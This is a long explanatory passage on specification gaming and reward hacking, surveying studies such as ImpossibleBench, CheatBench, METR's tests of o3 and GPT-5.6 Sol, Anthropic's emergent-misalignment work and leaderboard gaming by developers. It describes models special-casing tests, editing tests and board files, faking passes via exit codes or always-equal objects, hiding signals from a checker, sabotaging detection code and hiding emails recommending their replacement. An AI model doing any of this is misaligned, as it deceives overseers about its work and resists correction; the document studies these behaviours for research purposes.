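Reward models can have a similar preference. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw. For the legal and compliance questions, two attorneys drafted or revised the sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one to add a flaw while keeping its length and structure, which made it harder for a reward model to choose correctly from length or layout alone. Law students reviewed the resulting pairs.

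Over all the test pairs, the reward models preferred the sound answer between 68% and 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the flawed answer agreed too readily with the user or left out necessary caveats, they did so between 63% and 86% of the time. The models did particularly badly when caveats had been removed. One preferred the sound answer in only 21% of those pairs, so training a language model with it would have strongly rewarded sounding too certain. Larger models were not reliably better, since the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

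The pairs contain flaws chosen to be tempting, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary conversations. They still matter for training, because optimising against a reward model favours the answers it overrates.

Liu and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. They took cases where the reward model had preferred a flawed answer to a sound one, compared its internal representations of the two, then edited its final scoring step to respond less to the difference. This improved accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by an average of 21 percentage points. The test used fixed pairs of answers, so it can't establish whether an optimiser would find other flaws that the edited model still rewards.

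### Comments and hidden signals

Text in the work being judged can also sway a language model acting as a judge. Dharna and colleagues mention language models that manipulated a labelling system, citing research by Julien Pourcel and colleagues on ACES, a program that generates programming puzzles. ACES prompts a language model to write puzzles that require particular combinations of skills, and a language model then labels the skills each puzzle needs. The goal is a varied collection of puzzles, and the labels serve as a proxy for variety.

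Some of the generated puzzles contained comments that misled the labeller about the skills involved. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so a puzzle could get the desired label without requiring the corresponding skill. Deleting comments before labelling would prevent this, although a misleading function name might still fool the labeller. Software tests ignore comments, but they can be exploited in other ways.

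Automated judges of images can also be misled. CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, can learn to turn aerial photographs into street maps without training on matched pairs. One network makes a map from a photograph, and another is trained to reconstruct the photograph from the map. Training rewards maps that look realistic and reconstructions that match the original. The second reward is supposed to ensure that the map shows the right place.

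A street map leaves out most of what is in a photograph. Two buildings with different roofs can look identical on the map, so the visible map isn't enough to reconstruct details such as skylights. Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler noticed in 2017 that CycleGAN's reconstructions included these details even though the maps didn't appear to show them.

The first network had hidden the information in the map as a faint pattern, almost invisible to people, and the second network had learned to read it. Both rewards were high, and a person looking at the map would also have approved it. The researchers exposed the pattern by amplifying small differences in the image. They also found that a little added noise spoiled the reconstruction, and that an almost imperceptible change to a map could make the second network produce a photograph of a different place.

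## Language models that satisfy the grader without doing the task

GenProg passed a test of sorting order by returning an empty list, and language models have since found many more ways to pass software tests without doing the task. AI companies now rely on such tests to train language models. The tests look harder to fool than a person or a reward model because a program's output is either right or wrong.

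Researchers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models on programming tasks and on maths problems with known answers. For a programming task, the model writes a solution and a computer runs it against unit tests, short checks that each compare one output with the expected result. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

As an invented example, suppose a model has to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and these are the tests:

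```python
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

A correct solution contains the rule of the calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year except for centuries that 400 does not divide:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The following function passes the same tests by recognising the only year for which they expect a "yes":

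```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2024
```

Programmers call this special-casing. The reward favours the special-cased function over an honest attempt that used only the four-year rule, which would fail the test for 1900 and receive no reward. Yet over a 400-year cycle that includes 2024, the four-year rule is right for 397 years and the special-cased function for only 304.

One defence is to hide some of the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, withholds a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. A hidden test for 2028 would expose the special-cased function, but one for 2027 would not, because the function correctly answers "no" for that year. The agents in EvilGenie can also read the expected answers from a file or edit the script that runs the tests. Editing the script is closer to reward tampering.

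### Early cases at METR and OpenAI

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, one of the first detailed accounts of this behaviour in leading models. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. Instead, it copied the finished model the grader used for comparison, which left almost no work to time. In other tasks, it replaced the grader's timing function or searched the running program for the answer the grader had already computed.

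METR found exploits in about 30% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could usually read the whole scoring program there. On HCAST, it saw at most a few examples of how METR would score its work. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

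METR also tried changing the instructions on a task where the model cheated in 80% of runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports the results. "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. Asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%. None of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. Some of the differences between them may be due to chance, since every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests few runs.

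*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., March 2025) describes similar exploits that OpenAI had seen while training its own models. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the grader counted the early exit as success. Another raised an error that caused the testing software to skip a test. Both exploits could work on many tasks, unlike special-casing, which has to be tailored to particular tests.

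Rogero also quotes reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during training. One model that had to write a function called verify wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Another noticed that the tests only called the main program with empty input, so it planned to report success whenever the input was empty and leave the real work undone.

### A chess game against a stronger opponent

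In February 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They gave language models access to a computer's command line and told them to win against Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human player or any of the models they tested. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the text file that recorded the position of the pieces, which made Stockfish resign.

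The researchers reported that o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. The Decoder reported that two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, tried to cheat only after the researchers suggested it. Morris (2025) summarised the finding in the *Fortune* article *Sore loser* as "many AI models will cheat", which is broader than these results.

One objection is that nobody told the models to play fairly. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) quotes o1-preview's reasoning that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", which is a fairly literal reading of the prompt. The models also had no realistic chance of winning by ordinary play, so they may have taken the task as a test of whether they could find another way. The researchers thought the word "powerful" might have been enough to prompt the file editing.

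Later evidence suggests that the wording of the prompt strongly affects how often models cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a different chess test, designed by Goodhart Labs, in which the agent could secretly ask a chess engine for help. The original prompt described a test of whether the agent could beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". In 20 games with this prompt, GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed that one sentence to describe a test of chess ability against other players, the rates fell to 15% and zero.

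So the wording of the prompt probably explains much of the cheating in the Palisade study too, although nobody has shown this directly. If those models behaved like Astra, the wording would not explain all of the cheating, because Astra still consulted the engine in three of 20 games when the task looked possible.

### Tests that an honest solution must fail

To count exploits, researchers usually have to read what a model did and decide whether it was legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mostly avoids this by creating tasks that no honest solution can pass. The researchers took coding tasks from LiveCodeBench, which contains short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which contains real faults in software projects with many files. They then had a language model alter the unit tests to contradict the written description.

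If the correct value of f(2) is 4, the "one-off" version changes the expected value in one test to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the wrong one, so f(2) would have to equal both 4 and 5. In the main experiments, the models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. A model that followed these instructions would fail the tests, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

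GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The models used four kinds of exploit:

- They edited the tests.
- They special-cased the inputs that the tests used.
- They returned an object that claims to be equal to anything, so that it passes as both 4 and 5.
- They kept count of the calls to a function, so that it could return 4 the first time and 5 the second.

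Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, so the same fix helped some models more than others. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1 but could not prevent the other exploits. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues told models to submit a phrase requesting human intervention if they found an error in the task. Submitting the phrase ended the attempt. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

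ImpossibleBench also compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible, so high cheating rates with that prompt are weak evidence of a tendency to cheat. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt did not ask them to pass the tests. The strictest prompt reduced the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

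Phan and colleagues object that a model given an inconsistent test may fix the test and say so. Many programmers would welcome that, but ImpossibleBench counts it as cheating. A pass therefore shows that the model departed from its instructions, but not that it tried to deceive anyone. The evidence is slightly weaker for LiveCodeBench than for SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues discarded altered SWE-bench tests that the original solution could pass, but they had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tasks.

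### Eight settings, most of them outside programming

Most of these studies involve code, so the behaviour may be specific to programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which are not coding tasks.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link for rating the conversation more often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
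| Data entry | Inventing an answer when the file describing the task is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant itself more often than one recommending a replacement for a Slack assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Hard coding problems | The same |
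| Multiple choice with the scoring revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Multiple choice between two actions | Choosing an unwanted action because it earns a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. But when Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing, it read the scoring script, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary.

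The customer service and email figures need some caution because each is a difference between two rates, and the researchers counted negative differences as zero. A model with no real tendency to game would therefore sometimes show a small positive rate by chance, but never a negative one to offset it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested whether reasoning training makes gaming more common. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. They compared four pairs of publicly available models, where the second model in each pair was the first with more of this training. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These increases are relative, so a 170% rise would take a gaming rate of 10% to 27%.

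The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, where the first model had already learned from examples of reasoning. The average rise across the pairs was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The training included coding problems, so the models may have earned rewards for similar exploits on those problems, but the researchers could not inspect the training runs. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which compares closely related models on multi-step tasks with software tools, also links this kind of training to substantially more exploits.

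Part of the increase may just reflect greater ability. Before reasoning training, some models couldn't get far enough in the data entry task to cheat at it.

Letting the same model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it, so the behaviour does not always depend on a long written plan.

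Telling models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting lowered the rate for every model except Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate dropped almost to zero in the sales task but changed much less in the coding tasks. These instructions also named the exploit, which users can't do if they don't know about it.

### Rates for newer models

AI companies have since replaced the leading models in these studies, including o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, but newer models still cheat in tests. Rogero cites a METR report covering February and March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR did not trust its own measurement of the model's ability.

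CheatBench, from September 2026, allows a broader comparison. Phan and colleagues give agents a difficult task, make clear from the context that they expect honest work, and plant a clue to a shortcut, such as an answer file. An agent that opens the file is usually counted as cheating, but one that only notices the clue is not.

| Agent | Overall (ten categories) | Mathematical research | Board games | Software engineering |
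|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 82% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 93% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 100% | 15% |

These rates probably overstate how often the agents would cheat in ordinary work, because agents could not complete several of the tasks honestly. In the mathematics category, for instance, they had to prove open conjectures. In a jigsaw task, the checker rejected the correct number of pieces and accepted only a planted number. The agents may not have known that honest attempts would fail, but they received repeated rejections while a shortcut was available. Reading the first few lines of a forbidden file also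 counted as cheating, even if the agent never used them.

The agents could have cheated in ways that the researchers had not planned for, so a low score does not prove that they didn't cheat. How often a model cheats also depends on the software it runs in. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases on average across nine categories when it ran in its maker's own software, and in 97% in a general-purpose alternative.

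Cheating does not consistently rise or fall with ability. On the same tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did, and were also less likely to cheat after finding one. But Claude Opus 5 averaged 49% across the nine categories, while its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11%. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 also cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

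The best figure here for everyday use comes from the research group Transluce. According to Rogero, the group examined records of real coding sessions for agents that lied about succeeding or that weakened checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### How test exploits spread to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They took a model at an early stage of development and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew a model could exploit.

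The model learned the exploits, including ending the program with the exit code that normally signals success, so that the grader recorded a pass. At about the same point in training, it began to behave worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, although nobody had rewarded it for that. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to have good intentions in about half of its responses.

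Anthropic then trained the model on human preferences, as companies do for chatbots. According to Rogero, this removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Someone who tested the model only by chatting with it could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Another remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, worked better. During reinforcement learning, they added a line to the prompt telling the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%.

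Anthropic's explanation is that language models learn from text in which people who cheat often lie and do other harm as well, so rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions may strengthen that whole pattern of behaviour. If the prompt allows the exploit, the model is following instructions when it writes the same code, so rewarding it has less effect on its other behaviour. This is plausible and fits the result, but Rogero notes that researchers still understand the effect poorly and have found gaps in the protection. Inoculation also leaves the faulty tests in place, so the model still doesn't learn to solve the tasks.

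The experiment shows that the spread can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it does in normal training. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model about the exploits beforehand and picked tasks where the exploits would work.

### Whether the models know

Models often know that the behaviour is unwanted, at least in the sense that they can say so when asked. After one exploit, METR asked o3 ten times whether its approach had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. But the question may have hinted at the answer, and a model can recognise a fault afterwards without having considered it at the time.

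The effect of short reminders is better evidence that the models could recognize cheating while they were working. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their prompts, GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 47% to 3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 46% to 13%. The reminder doesn't define cheating, so to obey it, the models had to work out for themselves that opening the planted files was wrong.

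Models sometimes write that they shouldn't cheat just before they do. Claude Opus 5 was asked to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After several of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's submission. According to the recorded summary of its reasoning, it concluded that it shouldn't look at or copy the work, but its next command opened the file. The researchers chose this single transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

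In other cases, the written reasoning suggests that the model treats the exploit as part of the task. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes and thinks models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that writes "let's hack" has identified the shortcut but may not be treating it as cheating, since programmers also use "hack" for any quick fix.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) distinguishes a model's judgement of whether its solution does the intended task from its prediction of what the grader will accept. In its coding experiments, visible cheating did not appear until direct questioning also showed that the model had learned about the grader. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the exploits were not just lucky accidents, as those of Ofria's digital organisms were.

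Good behaviour is also weak evidence that a model understands its task. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether models in a gridworld would avoid a square that might shut them down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well for not resisting shutdown, but only because it mistook the square for an object it was supposed to collect.

A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero describes, tested the conflict more directly. The researchers trained o3 to believe certain things about what its users wanted and what the grading program preferred, then made the two conflict. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed.

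Misunderstanding what people want does not seem to fully explain why models cheat. Clearer instructions nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 59% on CheatBench after being told not to cheat. When the researchers told it to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, its score rose from 75% to 80%.

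## AI benchmark scores gamed by models and by developers

ImpossibleBench and CheatBench measure cheating, but most benchmarks are meant to measure ability, and cheating can distort their results. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and its score is a proxy for how well a model would do similar work elsewhere. A model can raise its score by exploiting the test while taking it, as o3 did in METR's tests in 2025. Its developer can also raise the score by choosing what to train on, which version to enter and which results to publish. A high rank attracts customers and investors, so developers care about leaderboards for much the same reasons universities care about their rankings.

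### One set of runs, three results

METR often summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It fits a curve to the model's success rates and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

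When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same software. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

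METR then had to decide how to score those runs. The following example uses invented numbers, with ten runs at each task length.

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If cheating runs are dropped | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
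| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The model's time horizon is 4 hours if runs with cheating count as failures and 16 hours if they are excluded. If they count as successes, the model still succeeds 80% of the time on the longest tasks, so estimating a time horizon requires extrapolating beyond the data.

METR's real figures differed even more. Its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

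METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while the 270-hour figure includes work it did not do. Dropping the runs skews the sample because Sol cheated more on some tasks than on others, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The two lower figures also depend on METR having caught the cheating, since an undetected exploit would count as a success.

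The standard figure is still the most useful of the three for estimating what Sol will do honestly under these conditions. To judge Sol's underlying ability, METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This is reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

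In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR and the safety group Redwood Research found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how their scorer worked (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Speed-ups from the AI CUDA Engineer

METR found the cheating before it published a score. The Japanese company Sakana AI did not catch the cheating in its own case before it announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's graphics chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes Sakana's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

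Sakana tested the system on KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford. A kernel is supposed to produce the same output as an existing program in less time, and its speed-up is the old time divided by the new one. If the existing program takes 1 millisecond, a good new kernel might take half a millisecond, for a speed-up of 2. A kernel that does no work might finish in a hundredth of a millisecond, for a speed-up of 100. The correctness check would normally reject it, but if a flaw in the check lets it pass, a search for the fastest kernel will select it over any kernel that does the work.

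Sakana had released its kernels along with a report by Lange and colleagues. A Twitter user ran the kernels and found that some were bogus. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company confirmed that the system had found a "memory exploit" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

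The statement does not explain the memory exploit in detail. It may have resembled one listed in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, where a kernel does nothing and the evaluation code reads the kernel's output from reused memory. If that memory still holds the correct answer from an earlier run, the empty kernel passes. Other listed kernels call existing library functions to do the work, or include real CUDA code that the program never runs.

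Nothing suggests that Sakana planned this, and it apologised for what it called an oversight. But a hundredfold improvement over widely used software should have prompted it to inspect the fastest kernels before announcing them. The error was easy to find because Sakana published the kernels. If it had released only the speed-up figures, its claim might have stood for much longer.

Sakana said it had strengthened its evaluation code to remove many of the loopholes and would revise the paper. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained a few months later on 180 KernelBench tasks that also exploited loopholes in the evaluation, for instance by copying the reference program. The researchers added strict rules to reject such answers. Their training raised the share of correct kernels from 56% to 82%, so reinforcement learning on this benchmark can produce real improvement if researchers keep closing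 the loopholes.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Developers have more control over public leaderboards, because they decide which model to enter. Chatbot Arena, one of the most influential, ranks models by votes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

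In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, mentioned "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on the Arena, close to the top. That version was different from the one anyone could download.

LMArena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the customised model tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

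Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the entry's name and, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta said it experimented with many versions and denied training on benchmarks. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun also criticised Meta in other ways, but his account on this point agrees with what LMArena had already established.

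The votes for the customised model were genuine, but Meta had optimised that model for the voters and used its score to advertise another. The released Maverick was still fairly good. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group tracked at the time, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

LMArena responded by listing the downloadable version and tightening its policies. This addressed the mismatch between the two models, but any developer can still train a model to write answers that voters like.

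### Choosing the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified another advantage for large developers. They could test many private variants on the Arena and reveal only the best result, because LMArena published scores only for models that became public. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before Llama 4's release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March.

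This can raise the published score even if every variant is equally good. Each score contains some luck from the particular prompts and voters, and the company picks the variant that had the most. Suppose that the errors in the 27 scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with the same standard error. The chance that all 27 scores are less than x standard errors too high is

Φ(x)²⁷

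where Φ(x) is the chance that a single score is. For x = 2, this is 0.9772²⁷, or about 54%. So there is a 46% chance that at least one variant scores more than two standard errors above its true level. The expected value of the highest score is also about two standard errors above the true level.

If each vote between evenly matched models is like a coin toss, the standard error of a model's win rate after 2,000 votes is 0.5/√2,000, or about 1.1 percentage points. That is roughly 8 points on the Arena's scale. After 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 points.

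| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, after 2,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 | 14 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Going from 1 variant to 10 adds 12 points after 2,000 votes, while going from 27 to 50 adds only about 2.

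Singh and colleagues suggested much larger gains, but they are inconsistent about the size. They report in one passage that testing 10 variants in their simulation added about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 added about 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these figures depend on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, reasonably close to the 14 points in the table.

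LMArena is therefore probably right about how much luck alone affects scores. But real variants also differ in how much voters like them, and choosing the most popular one raises the score even when there are many votes. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is fair if votes measure quality well, but a developer can also win votes with a model it doesn't release, as happened with Llama 4.

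Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But four other models ranked between the copies, so a company that could hide the lower score would have gained those places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

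If 38 points covered only nine places there, about 16 points of luck probably doesn't explain Maverick's fall from near the top to 32nd. The customisation probably mattered much more. Meta has not published its 27 private scores, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it gained from choosing among them.

LMArena says that selection bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 more votes after release. A score based only on those new votes would have no selection bias. But if the score combines them with 2,000 votes from before the developer chose which model to release, half of the original bias remains, or about 8 points for the best of 27 models.

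Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena committed to neither in its reply. It said that every developer could already test as many models as it had capacity for. Singh and colleagues, however, found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about private testing. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

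The two-standard-error figure is too high for many other benchmarks, because variants that answer the same fixed set of questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that, in their illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of these, 391 were too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even if nobody had selected the best of several variants.

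### Faulty tests and remembered answers

A benchmark score can mislead without anyone gaming it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each, a model gets the existing code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and remove those with bad tests or unclear descriptions.

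In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

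In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description, so a working fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description had not requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other faults.

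OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved all the others would score around 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so there may have been little room left for honest improvement. The 84% ceiling is approximate because some of the flawed problems were extremely difficult but not impossible, and the 362 problems outside the audit may also have faults.

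The audit also found contamination, meaning that some of the problems or solutions had been in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of original fixes or problem descriptions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced the exact change and its line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so its prompts could have leaked some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases and reviewed the examples it published by hand.

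Neither fault is specification gaming by itself. A narrow test lowers the score of a model that solved the problem, and no optimiser benefits from that. Contamination can raise a score, but it can happen because developers train on large amounts of public code, which is also where SWE-bench gets its problems. It becomes gaming if a developer includes test problems in the training data to raise the score. OpenAI's audit provides no evidence that any developer did this.

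Contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django web framework had added this parameter in about version 4.1. An equally skilled programmer who didn't know this would probably have failed. Passing an unfair test here, unlike on ImpossibleBench, may only mean that the model reproduced the original code from its training data.

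OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found much less contamination. The best models' pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. Better programming, contamination and exploits can all produce such a rise, and telling them apart requires examining the tests and the models' solutions.

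## Universities and the U.S. News rankings

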